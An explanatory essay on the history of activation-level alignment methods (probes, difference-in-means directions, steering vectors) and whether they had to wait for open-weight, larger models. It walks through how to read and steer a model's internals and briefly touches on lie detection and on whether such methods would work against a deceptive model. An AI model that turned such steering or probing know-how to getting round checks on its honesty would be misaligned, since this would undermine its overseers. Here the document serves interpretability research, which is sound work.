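# Did activation-based alignment methods have to wait for open-weight models and larger scale?

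## What are activation-level methods, and what delay needs explaining?

Activation-level methods are ways to study or control a neural network through its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, apply these methods to language models, which are networks trained to predict text. One method uses a model's activations to estimate whether a statement is true. Another changes them to give the model's output a friendlier tone. Neither changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training.

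The simplest of these methods take a few lines of code and little computation. But simple versions aimed at alignment became common only in 2022 and 2023, some years after outsiders could first download a capable language model. Researchers may have overlooked an easy idea, or they may have had to wait for models that were both good enough and open enough to try it on.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. If h is the vector at one token's position when it enters a layer, the next layer receives

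h + (what this layer computed).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass, and the model writes a paragraph with one forward pass per token.

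Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector at a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence before it. A small conventional network then processes each token's vector separately.

An activation is a vector that the network computes at one layer while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input. According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

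This design suits researchers who want to intervene in the model's computation. Each layer passes information to later layers by adding to the stream, and what it adds stays there until a later layer removes it. Adding a vector halfway up the stack is therefore the same kind of operation that the layers perform. Single entries in the stream's vector have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that connect to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So it makes more sense to look for a concept along a direction, which is a weighted combination of many entries, than in a single entry. If moving along some direction changes how strongly a concept is present, the model has a linear representation of that concept. The architecture doesn't guarantee that a given model represents a concept such as honesty in this way.

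### Reading activations

The standard tool for reading activations is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict some property from them. A probe multiplies the activation by a matrix of its own weights, adds a constant and outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusts only the probe, so probing does not change the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used probes on image networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

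In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe (a simple classifier) on the raw input got 99% of the test images wrong. The error fell almost steadily with depth, reaching 31% at the last block of layers. Deeper layers can't add information about a photograph that the pixels lacked, but they hold the information in a form that a simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the same image file as code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the picture would let someone recognize the lion in time to escape.

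Probes can also mislead. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe shows that information is available at a layer, but not that the network uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output.

Training a probe is a small job by the standards of machine learning, but there is a way to get a direction without training anything. Collect activations on examples that have the property and on examples that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

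d = (mean of positive activations) − (mean of negative activations).

This is the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, computed it from true and false statements on simple topics, such as which country a city is in. They also gave a reason to prefer it to logistic regression, the usual way of training a probe. Suppose truth runs along one direction and a second feature, such as sentence length, runs along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups, which tilts the boundary to cancel the second feature, so the direction it returns is no longer that of truth. Subtracting averages avoids this tilt, as long as true and false statements are equally long on average. If they are not, d also includes length, so the result depends heavily on the choice of examples.

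Marks and Tegmark found that the difference in means was about as accurate as logistic regression, and that changing activations along its direction had more effect on the model's output. When they added a correction for how the data vary within each group, the result coincided with linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) still uses the uncorrected version to look for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, with 1,600 sentences per probe.

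### An example in two dimensions

Imagine a model whose activations have only two entries. Three friendly sentences produce the activations (4, 3), (6, 3) and (5, 6), with mean (5, 4). Three hostile ones produce (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (2, 2). Then

d = (5, 4) − (2, 2) = (3, 2).

We classify a new sentence by measuring how far its activation lies along d. The usual method is to multiply the activation by d entry by entry, add the products, and label the sentence friendly if the total is above zero. The boundary between the two labels then always runs through the origin, so this works well only if the origin lies between the two groups. Here it doesn't, so we first subtract the midpoint of the two means, (3.5, 3), from the activation.

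Suppose the new sentence has the activation h = (2, 3). Subtracting the midpoint gives (−1.5, 0). The score is then 3 × (−1.5) + 2 × 0 = −4.5, so the sentence counts as hostile.

Steering uses the same vector for a different purpose. Instead of measuring h along d, one replaces it during the forward pass with

h' = h + c·d,

where c is a number that sets the strength, and lets the remaining layers carry on from h'. A vector used in this way is a steering vector. For the hostile sentence above, different strengths give the following results.

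| Strength c | New activation h' | Score | Reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | −4.5 | hostile |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 4) | 2 | friendly |
| 1 | (5, 5) | 8.5 | friendly |
| 10 | (32, 23) | 125.5 | friendly |

The last row is probably the worst choice, even though it has the best score. No sentence in the example produced an activation near (32, 23), and later layers may well produce nonsense when they receive a vector so unlike any from training. The table also doesn't show whether steering at any strength would make the model's text friendlier. A direction can separate two groups perfectly without affecting the output, so every steering vector needs testing on generated text.

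### What it costs

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, reduced the recipe to a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and recorded the activations at a chosen layer, did the same with "Hate", subtracted the second recording from the first, and multiplied the difference by c. They then ran the model on the text to be continued, added the result at the same layer, and let the pass finish. With one example on each side, the difference in means is the difference between the two recordings.

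Computing the direction therefore takes two forward passes, or six in the toy example above, and no gradient descent, the procedure of repeated small corrections by which networks learn. For GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the recording at each token's position is a vector of 1,600 numbers. No formula supplies the layer or the strength, so Turner and colleagues tuned both by trial, and found the middle layers the most effective. Each trial means running the model again with another setting, which takes seconds.

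Fine-tuning, the usual way to change a model's behaviour, runs the model on many examples, calculates how a small change to each adjustable weight would reduce the error, and updates those weights over many rounds. This takes more memory, data and time than computing a difference in means. It also changes the model itself, whereas a researcher can switch a steering vector off.

### Who can run them

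Activation-level methods require access to a model's intermediate computation, because they record activations at a layer and change them before the next layer runs. Anyone who has the weights can do both, since they can run the network on their own machine and pause it at any point. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters outsiders can download and run, whether or not its data and code are public.

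A closed model runs on its developer's servers. Users send text and receive text, sometimes with token probabilities. The model computes those probabilities after its last layer, and users cannot recover the full middle-layer activations from them, let alone change those activations. Activation-level methods therefore cannot be used through such a service. They do not strictly require open weights, though, because a company could in principle keep the weights private and offer an interface that lets users read and change activations.

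The experiments of Turner and colleagues show the division. They steered only models they could download: GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA-3. They used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which were closed, only to score the steered text for fluency and relevance to its topic. Staff at the companies that trained the closed models never faced this restriction and could have tried the same method on them at any time.

### Three and a half years

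Lack of access cannot explain the whole delay, because one fairly capable model was open early. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over 2019, ending with the weights and code of the largest version. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates this final release to November 5. At four bytes per weight, the largest version takes up about 6 gigabytes, which a good consumer graphics card of the time could hold.

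Turner and colleagues first described steering GPT-2 XL with differences between prompts in May 2023, 42 months after the model's weights became publicly available in 2019. Using those same weights, they got the model to continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. The method required no new mathematics. Researchers had been doing arithmetic on word vectors since 2013, and by 2016 they were adding "smile" vectors to the internal states of image generators.

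More elaborate versions of the technique came first. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, Dathathri and colleagues had by 2020 published a method that alters a language model's activations with the help of a separately trained classifier, and Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors by gradient descent in 2022. Researchers therefore had the idea of controlling a model through its activations soon after GPT-2 XL came out. The version that any programmer could have tried in an afternoon did not appear until 2023, and Li and colleagues independently published a similar method that same year. We would expect such a cluster if some missing condition had just been met, but a sudden growth of interest in language models would produce it too.

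A technique's discovery lag is the time between when it could first have been tried successfully and when it was published. For steering with prompt differences, the lag is about three and a half years if it starts in November 2019, or slightly more if one of the smaller GPT-2 models released earlier that year would have been good enough. For steering with activation vectors of any kind, the lag is shorter because the work of 2020 and 2022 counts. The start date also depends on what counts as success. Making GPT-2 XL talk about love or weddings shows that steering works, but if the aim is to learn something about controlling systems that might deceive their users, the lag may have started later.

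The cause of the delay affects where alignment research should look for its next gains. If the simple methods would have worked and taught something useful in 2019 but nobody tried them, the field was short of ideas, or of people with time to test obvious ones. In that case, other simple techniques probably remain untested today, and funders should pay for more researchers and for quick experiments on existing models. If the methods had to wait for better open models, a larger field in 2020 would have run the same experiments and learned little. The field would then have lacked access to suitable models, which can be widened by releasing weights, at some risk of misuse, or by offering interfaces that let outside researchers read and change activations inside closed systems.

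## What exactly does the precondition explanation claim?

According to the precondition explanation, simple activation-level methods became common at about the time they became worth trying. Before that, researchers could not run them, or would have seen them fail, or would have learned little from seeing them work. The argument has three premises:

1. Outsiders had no access to the activations of the most capable language models.
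2. The models that outsiders could download lacked linear representations of abstract concepts.
3. Success on those models would have said little about alignment.

Conclusion: the delay does not show that the field missed an easy idea.

The argument needs premise 1 and either premise 2 or premise 3. Premise 1 rules out experiments by outsiders in 2020 on capable closed models, which leaves weaker open-weight models. An experiment on one of those could have failed (premise 2) or worked without teaching anyone much (premise 3). A critic who finds usable directions for abstract concepts in GPT-2 XL therefore refutes premise 2, but to overturn the conclusion must also refute premise 3 by showing that the result would have mattered.

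Premise 2 is about concepts more closely related to alignment, such as whether a statement is true, than love and weddings, for which Turner and colleagues showed that GPT-2 XL had usable directions. Premise 1 covers only outsiders, so if staff at the companies with closed models didn't try these methods either, their delay needs another explanation. The conclusion is also fairly modest, because it could be true even if nobody had thought of the idea, as long as having the idea wouldn't have helped.

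### Leong's case for simple methods

Both sides of the dispute appear in Chris Leong's 2023 post *Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Leong recalls that when he became interested in alignment, many people believed only a genius could make progress. He thinks this belief still leads people to overcomplicate their work, and he lists recent results that came from simple methods.

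Most of Leong's examples use linear tools. Contrast-consistent search trains a linear probe to find truth in a model's activations, using an objective with only two terms. One term pushes the probabilities that a statement is true and that it is false towards summing to one, and the other pushes them away from 0.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues detected lies by fitting a logistic regression to a model's answers to follow-up questions. Dictionary learning uses a network with one hidden layer to separate activations into features. Leong also includes steering by activation addition. Other examples are linear probes that found the state of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, and latitude, longitude and time in language models. His last two examples come from OpenAI, which used a language model to label neurons and trained InstructGPT to follow instructions using human feedback.

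To explain why such simple methods worked, Leong observes that everything on the list except the two OpenAI projects looks for linear representations. (The lie detector fits loosely, because it reads answers rather than activations.) The OpenAI projects depended directly on capable models, while the linear methods, he writes, "arguably" depend on capability indirectly. Linear representations are useful to a model, so better training methods are more likely to produce them. This would be a mechanism for premise 2, but Leong doesn't measure it or give a model size at which the representations should appear, so GPT-2 XL might already have been large enough.

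Leong also warns against ignoring a simple approach because somebody would have found it already if it worked. If a method has only recently become workable, its absence from earlier work is poor evidence against it now. He does accept the inference for agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, where the problems have been around long enough that someone would probably have found any simple solution. For work on real models, each new generation may make old ideas worth another look. His advice is therefore sound under either explanation of the delay, and we couldn't use its success to decide which one is right.

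Leong himself suspects that all the methods are still very far from what alignment needs, and he concedes that contrast-consistent search was less successful than people had hoped. One commenter wanted him to address whether the methods scale and whether they would work on a deceptive model. Another thought researchers had been lucky with language models, and expected more unsafe behaviour from agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan ahead. If these doubts are right, success on the models of 2023 may also have been weak evidence about alignment, and premise 3 can't explain why the methods took off that year.

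### Impossible, costly or uninformative

"The methods had to wait" could mean that they were impossible, either because no outsider could run them or because they would have failed whatever anyone did. It could also mean that they were possible but expensive, for example because an outsider would first have had to train a capable model, or that they were possible, even cheap, but uninformative. The success with GPT-2 XL shows that the methods were not impossible for that model. It doesn't show what an experiment on a more capable model would have cost in 2020, or whether alignment researchers would have changed their plans after seeing the result.

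Research on training methods shows why it helps to distinguish what is impossible from what takes a lot of resources. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two modern language models and estimated the computation used to develop each. Half would have fitted under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2. The other half exceeded the cap but may still have been possible under it, since developers with plenty of computation have little reason to look for the method that uses the least.

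A simple rule connects the three meanings. Try a method when

p·V > c,

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of a success, and c is the cost of trying, including whatever else the researcher could have done with the time. "Impossible" means that p is close to zero or that no affordable c exists, "costly" means that c is large, and "uninformative" means that V is small.

The numbers below are invented. V and c are in days of a researcher's work, so V is the number of days the field would be willing to spend on the result.

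| Who tries it, and on what | p | V | p·V | c | Worth trying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider in 2020, GPT-2 XL | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 10 | no |
| Outsider in 2020, own copy of a capable closed model | 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 10,000 | no |
| Employee in 2020, the same model | 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 10 | yes |
| Outsider in 2023, capable open-weight model | 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 10 | yes |

Open weights lower c from 10,000 to 10 because nobody has to train a copy. Scale raises p and V, increasing their product from 4 to 200. With these numbers, the precondition explanation is right about outsiders, but the employee should have started in 2020.

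Different values of V or p can reverse the verdict on GPT-2 XL, though. Raising V from 20 to 60 makes p·V equal 12, which is more than the cost, and raising p to 0.6 has the same effect. The rule also gives no value to a failure, although a failed attempt might have taught researchers something about how GPT-2 XL represents concepts. If a failure is worth F, we add (1 − p)·F to the left-hand side, and an F of 8 days is then enough to justify the attempt.

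The field missed an easy idea if nobody tried it even though p·V exceeded c, given what people knew at the time. So p has to be the probability a sensible researcher would have assigned before seeing the result. We have no record of such an estimate from 2019, but we have one from early 2023. In *Maze-solving agents*, Turner had steered a small network that moves a mouse through mazes towards cheese, subtracting a "cheese vector" to make the mouse ignore the cheese. Before his team published its results on GPT-2, he estimated the probability that the same method could quickly change tendencies such as niceness in a language model. His estimate started at 60%, fell to 35%, and rose to 65% after further results and some reading of related work.

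Three readers who had just seen the maze results replied with forecasts. They put the chance that at least one such vector would work in language models at 85%, 90% and 95%. Their estimates ranged from 80% to 95% for a "speaking French" vector, but only from 10% to 50% for a "truth-telling" vector, the concept that matters most for alignment. The team then spent about an hour looking for a French vector in GPT-2 XL and didn't find one. A researcher in 2019 would probably have given lower estimates for all three.

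Trying an idea could take very little effort. After five minutes' thought, Turner found a second vector for the maze network, which draws the mouse to the top-right corner. He gave his first idea a 30% chance of working, and it did. If an attempt takes an hour and p is 0.3, it is worth making as long as a success is worth a little over three hours. This weakens the claim that steering GPT-2 XL was not worth the trouble. But the five minutes came after months of work on the same network, including a failed search for more vectors in January, and a fair estimate of c should include some of that work.

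Leong used the same kind of reasoning in *Retroactive funding for Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches*, where he asked donors to pay him for the earlier post. He expected the post to be worth more than he was asking if it had over a 2% chance of leading someone to a result as good as those on his list. With p at 0.02, this holds if such a result is worth at least fifty times the payment. Joseph Bloom, who had recently published related research, replied that the field was not short of ambitious, optimistic people and that he would rather see more results. In terms of the rule, Bloom thought p was low because the people the post might inspire were already at work.

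### What each premise predicts

If access was the obstacle, researchers inside the laboratories should have used these methods before outsiders did. If they didn't, that would count against premise 1, but not decisively, because a company may have had few people working on alignment or may have kept its results private.

Outsiders' publications should also cluster after releases of open-weight models. For example, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues used a difference in means to steer Llama 2 Chat in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which they could not have done before Meta released the model. But every paper about a model comes after the model, whatever caused the delay. Stronger evidence would be a method that researchers had tried without success on older models and then got to work on a new release. Successes on old models, such as the one with GPT-2 XL, count against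 the premise.

If premise 2 is right, later methods should fail on earlier models, or at least work noticeably worse. A commenter on Leong's post relayed a way to test this, which is to train a linear probe for the same concept on several models and compare its accuracy across sizes. Another commenter preferred to erase the concept from the activations and see whether the model could still use it. In 2023 it was not obvious that size would help, and Turner's three readers put the probability that steering works better in larger models at only 55%, 55% and 75%.

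If premise 3 is true, there should be early successes that had little effect on alignment research. But the rival explanation predicts much the same, because a result that nobody notices has no effect either. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know whether alignment researchers read the early work and set it aside or never came across it.

Premises 2 and 3 also make opposite predictions about any given model and concept, because one predicts that the method will fail and the other that it will succeed but be uninformative. Defenders of the precondition explanation should say in advance which outcome they expect in a particular case, such as truth in GPT-2 XL, because otherwise they can fit the explanation to any result.

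### What a retrospective test can show

In a retrospective test, researchers run a later method on an earlier model. If the method works, it was possible on that model from the day of release, and anyone who still thinks it had to wait must argue that it would have taken too much effort or been uninformative. The test doesn't show how much effort the experiment would have taken at the time, because the researchers running it have later software and other people's code. It also doesn't show how researchers at the time would have interpreted the result.

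The main weakness is that the tester already knows where to look. Leong says that when he first saw contrast-consistent search, he had no idea how anyone could have thought of it, but later he could reconstruct it in a few steps. If you suspect that networks are more linear than they seem, and you know about linear probes, you would look for a direction for truth and ask which properties of truth a probe could use. One is consistency, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. He adds that merely knowing to look for linear structure would be "a massive headstart". A researcher in 2019 had some of that head start from arithmetic on word vectors, but had not seen this approach work for truth in a language model.

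Testers can reduce this advantage by fixing their choices beforehand. Turner had found the cheese vector in one of 15 maze networks, which differed in where the cheese could appear during training. Before looking at results from the other 14, he gave an 80% chance that the technique would visibly work on at least 7 of them. It worked on nearly all of them with essentially the same code. Someone testing GPT-2 XL could likewise choose the prompts, layer and strength on another model, keep them unchanged, and report every attempt. The tester would still know that the method was worth trying, which no one knew in 2019.

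A failed test is hard to interpret too. If a method fails on GPT-2 XL, the model may lack the direction, or the tester may have looked for it in the wrong way. Before the success with Othello that Leong lists, other researchers had trained linear probes on an Othello-playing model's activations to classify each square as black or white, and found no good linear representation of the board. Neel Nanda found one by testing whether a square held "my colour", meaning the colour of the player to move.

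Small models can also mislead researchers about how useful a method is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, using models of at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. A researcher who tested only the smallest models would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) found that some innovations that improve large models made the smallest models it tested worse.

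These experiments concern ways of training a model, and activation-level methods may not depend on scale in the same way. But Sanderson and colleagues also point out that researchers may identify an innovation in small experiments even when its main benefits come later, at scale. So even if steering became useful only in large models, someone could have discovered it in GPT-2.

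## Which models could outsiders study, and did discoveries follow their release?

According to premise 1, outsiders had no access to the activations of the most capable language models. This became true in June 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3 and kept its weights private. Before that, outsiders had much better access.

### The releases

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps. It announced the full model in *Better language models and their implications* (February 14, 2019) but published only a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters, because it worried about malicious use. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model in November. By August, four research organizations were also analysing the unreleased full model as OpenAI's partners.

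The final step in GPT-2's release may not have mattered much. OpenAI reported a Cornell survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version released in August scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. Credible text is a crude sign of what a model represents internally, but if the August version was already good enough to steer, the lag for Turner and colleagues' method was 45 months rather than 42.

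The table below continues the list up to Llama 2. "Memory" is the space the largest version's weights take up at two bytes per parameter, a common precision for running a model.

| Model (developer) | Released | Largest version | Access | Chat version at release | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Feb–Nov 2019 | 1.5B | open download | no | 3 GB |
| T5 (Google) | Oct 2019 | 11B | open download | no | 22 GB |
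| GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) | Mar 2021 | 2.7B | open download | no | 5 GB |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | Jun 2021 | 6B | open download | no | 12 GB |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | Feb 2022 | 20B | open download | no | 40 GB |
| OPT (Meta) | May 2022 | 175B | open up to 66B, largest on request | no | 350 GB |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | Jul 2022 | 176B | open download, with limits on use | no | 352 GB |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Feb 2023 | 65B | approved researchers, then leaked | no | 130 GB |
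| Pythia (EleutherAI) | Apr 2023 | 12B | open download | no | 24 GB |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Jul 2023 | 70B | open download under Meta's licence | yes | 140 GB |

In late 2019, outsiders could study models close to the frontier. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. T5, which has a slightly different design with separate stacks of layers for reading and writing text, was about seven times the size of GPT-2. Premise 1 was therefore barely true for the seven months between November 2019 and June 2020, when anyone who wanted to steer a leading language model could have done so.

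GPT-3 then opened a wide gap between closed and open models. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and about 65 times as many as GPT-Neo, the next open model of the GPT type. GPT-Neo came from EleutherAI, a group that had started in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In early 2022, EleutherAI members Black, Biderman and colleagues wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that, as far as they knew, their 20-billion-parameter model was the largest of its kind with public weights. The first open models of GPT-3's size, OPT and BLOOM, came 23 and 25 months after GPT-3.

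Meta released LLaMA on February 24, 2023, under a noncommercial licence. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company promised to decide applications case by case, from academics and from researchers in government, civil society and industry. Meta lost control of the weights about a week later. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that somebody had posted a download link on the forum 4chan and that copies then spread through file-sharing networks. Senators complained in a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent within days of the announcement. University researchers could already apply to Meta for access, so the leak probably mattered most to independent researchers, who do a good deal of the work on alignment.

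Of the ten models, Llama 2 was the first to have a chat version at release, though instruction-following versions of T5 and BLOOM had appeared in late 2022. Researchers who wanted to study how an assistant behaves, rather than how a network continues text, therefore had to wait longer than the base models' release dates suggest.

### Memory

A downloadable model is useful only to someone who can load it. At two bytes per parameter, the memory in gigabytes is twice the number of parameters in billions:

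- 1.5 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 3 GB
- 7 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 14 GB
- 175 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 350 GB

Activations need some room on top of this, and at four bytes per parameter all three figures double.

In 2019 a high-end gaming card had about 11 GB of memory, too little for the largest T5. By the end of 2020 gaming cards had up to 24 GB and data-centre cards up to 80 GB. GPT-J therefore fitted on hardware that a keen hobbyist might own. The largest versions of OPT and BLOOM needed at least five data-centre cards.

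Spreading a model over several machines also makes experiments harder to write. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, put the limit for a well-equipped laboratory at around 70 billion parameters. Beyond that, researchers have to divide the model among machines and adapt their code to match. A steering experiment that takes a few lines of code on one card then requires much more engineering. Although outsiders could in principle read the activations of a GPT-3-sized model from mid-2022, few had the equipment or were willing to do that work.

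LLaMA reduced the model size needed to reach a given level of ability. Meta trained relatively small models on a lot of text, using one trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 trillion for the two largest. In *Introducing LLaMA*, Willison quotes the developers' claim that the 13-billion-parameter model beats GPT-3 on most benchmarks and runs on a single graphics card. At two bytes per parameter, its weights need 26 GB of memory, about a thirteenth of what GPT-3's would need.

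Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, lowered the memory requirement further. A 7-billion-parameter model shrinks from 14 GB to 7 GB at eight bits per weight and to 3.5 GB at four. Convenient eight-bit tools for large language models appeared in 2022 and four-bit ones in 2023. They made LLaMA much easier to run, but the largest models were still difficult because 175 billion parameters take up about 88 GB even at four bits.

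LLaMA mainly lowered c, the cost of an attempt in the previous section's rule, for models as capable as GPT-3. Outsiders had no access to such models in 2020, expensive access in 2022, and cheap access in 2023. I think this account is closer to the truth than the stronger claim that outsiders couldn't run the methods.

### Software

PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, already let researchers interrupt a forward pass in 2019 through hooks, functions that run whenever data passes through a chosen layer. In a small example with Llama 3.1, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in one layer to a fixed value while the model reads "The truth is the", and the model then predicts "lie" as the next word. This takes six lines of code with PyTorch hooks and three with their own library, NNsight.

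Specialized libraries came later, with TransformerLens and baukit in 2022 and pyvene and NNsight in 2024. They made experiments easier to write, but not noticeably faster to run. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries on GPT-2 XL, three loaded the model in under four seconds and TransformerLens took nine. All four then ran a standard intervention on 32 examples in about a fifth of a second or less. These timings come from modern data-centre hardware, so an experimenter in 2019 would have waited longer, but hardly long enough to abandon the experiment.

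A lack of software therefore can't have prevented anyone from steering GPT-2 XL, but it may have discouraged people who weren't comfortable writing hooks. Whether anyone tries an idea with a modest chance of success can depend on whether it takes an hour or a day.

### A prediction from 2021

EleutherAI had argued for open weights on alignment grounds well before the methods became widely used. In *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021), the group claimed that some important safety research requires large pretrained models, and that interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, requires access to the weights. It also thought that some abilities worth studying appear only at larger scales, such as few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt.

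EleutherAI argued that this benefit outweighed the risk. It judged that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done once OpenAI's paper had shown that such a model was possible and fairly simple to build. Well-funded organizations were already building their own, and EleutherAI listed six large models as evidence. The group also argued that, since GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, researchers could study models of that size before more dangerous ones arrived. But it said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters.

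In 2021, people who cared about alignment identified access as an obstacle and expected research to follow once they removed it. Their expectation is useful evidence because they stated it before the research appeared, so it can't be put down to hindsight. Some research did follow, including contrast-consistent search and work by Turner and colleagues, both of which used GPT-J.

But steering with prompt differences didn't appear until 23 months after GPT-J's release in June 2021, even though the model fit on a gaming graphics card and came from a community that wanted to do interpretability research. Defenders of the precondition explanation could reply that GPT-J was too weak to be worth the effort, but then they are relying on premises 2 and 3, and access explains little of the timing.

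### Did the methods follow the releases?

The next table lists six activation-level methods, each with a model its team used. The last column shows the time since LLaMA's release in February 2023, with a minus sign for methods that came before it.

| Method | Published | Model used | Months after that model | Months after LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues, control with a classifier | Dec 2019 | GPT-2, 355M | 7 | −38 |
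| Subramani and colleagues, vectors from gradient descent | May 2022 | GPT-2, 124M | 39 | −9 |
| Contrast-consistent search | Dec 2022 | GPT-J | 18 | −2 |
| Turner and colleagues, prompt differences | May 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 42 | 3 |
| Li and colleagues, steering towards truthful answers | Jun 2023 | LLaMA, 7B | 4 | 4 |
| Rimsky and colleagues, difference in means | Dec 2023 | Llama 2 Chat | 5 | 10 |

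The papers by Li et al. and Rimsky et al. fit the access story well, since both appeared within five months of a new model becoming available. But these short intervals are weaker evidence than they look. Any 2023 paper on Llama 2 had to appear within five months of the model's release, whatever prompted it. Eight of the ten models in the earlier table also came out between March 2021 and July 2023, about one every four months, so almost any paper from those years followed some release closely.

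The remaining four methods didn't need anything released in 2023. Three of them predate LLaMA, and the fourth, by Turner and colleagues, used weights from 2019. Without LLaMA, researchers would still have had the basic techniques by mid-2023.

LLaMA could still explain why the techniques became common, if not why they were invented. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on November 30, 2022, only twelve weeks before LLaMA, is another possible cause. It drew people and money into language model research, including alignment, and would probably have led to more papers on activations even without a new open model. Contrast-consistent search appeared about a week after ChatGPT, so work on it must have started earlier. For anything published from the spring of 2023 onwards, though, the dates can't separate the two causes.

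Which models researchers chose to study is more informative. If growing interest in these methods drove the research, work should have increased on old and new models alike. If the release of LLaMA drove it, most of the new work should have been on LLaMA and its descendants, with researchers abandoning weaker models. Two surveys of the literature give some indication of which happened.

### What researchers did with open weights

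In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied what researchers do with model weights. For each of eight families of open models, they read up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. Of the 557 papers they reviewed, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights, or 242 after removing duplicates.

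| Model family | Papers reviewed | Papers needing weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 | 49 |
| Llama 2 | 100 | 58 |
| Llama 3 | 100 | 50 |
| All eight families | 557 | 258 |

Roughly 70 of the qualifying papers (about 27%) examined a model's internals. That category includes weights and architecture as well as activations, so fewer papers used activation-level methods. Miller and colleagues found 137 papers that used closed models, and almost all of them only prompted the models. Eight fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's service, which gave researchers a few training statistics but no view of the model's internals. This strongly supports the part of premise 1 about closed models.

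The counts for GPT-2 and Llama 2 are a poor guide to which model led to more research, because the limit of 100 papers hides the difference in volume. In the full search results, 1,163 papers with at least two citations mentioned GPT-2 in the title or abstract by September 2024, against 522 for Llama 2. GPT-2 had been out for 67 months and Llama 2 for only 14, so an average of about 17 papers a month mentioned GPT-2 and about 37 mentioned Llama 2. Llama 2, the newer and better model, attracted work faster, but it also arrived when the field was much larger. The survey can't show what happened when the first LLaMA, GPT-J, OPT and Pythia came out, because they aren't among its eight families.

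Outsiders were also inserting vectors into GPT-2 in 2021, long before ChatGPT. Miller and colleagues describe prefix-tuning, a method that Stanford researchers published that year and that other papers have since cited more than 4,000 times. It adapts GPT-2 to a task by keeping the model's weights fixed and training a set of vectors that the model treats like the activations of extra tokens at the start of the text. The method is closely related to steering, although the researchers trained the vectors for particular tasks instead of subtracting one activation from another.

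### Why many researchers stayed with weaker models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability research and removed tutorials, papers without experiments, papers that used only closed or custom-built models, and anything published before 2019. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

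Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more, although better open models were available by then. If only lack of access had held the field back, we would expect researchers to have switched to the stronger models once they could download them.

Some models released in 2023 also scored below 40%, however. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored about 35%, and the Pythia models, which EleutherAI built for this kind of research, scored close to chance. Some of the 60.6% were therefore using new models, so the figure doesn't rule out that new releases made a difference, though it does show that many researchers were content with models far below the best they could have downloaded.

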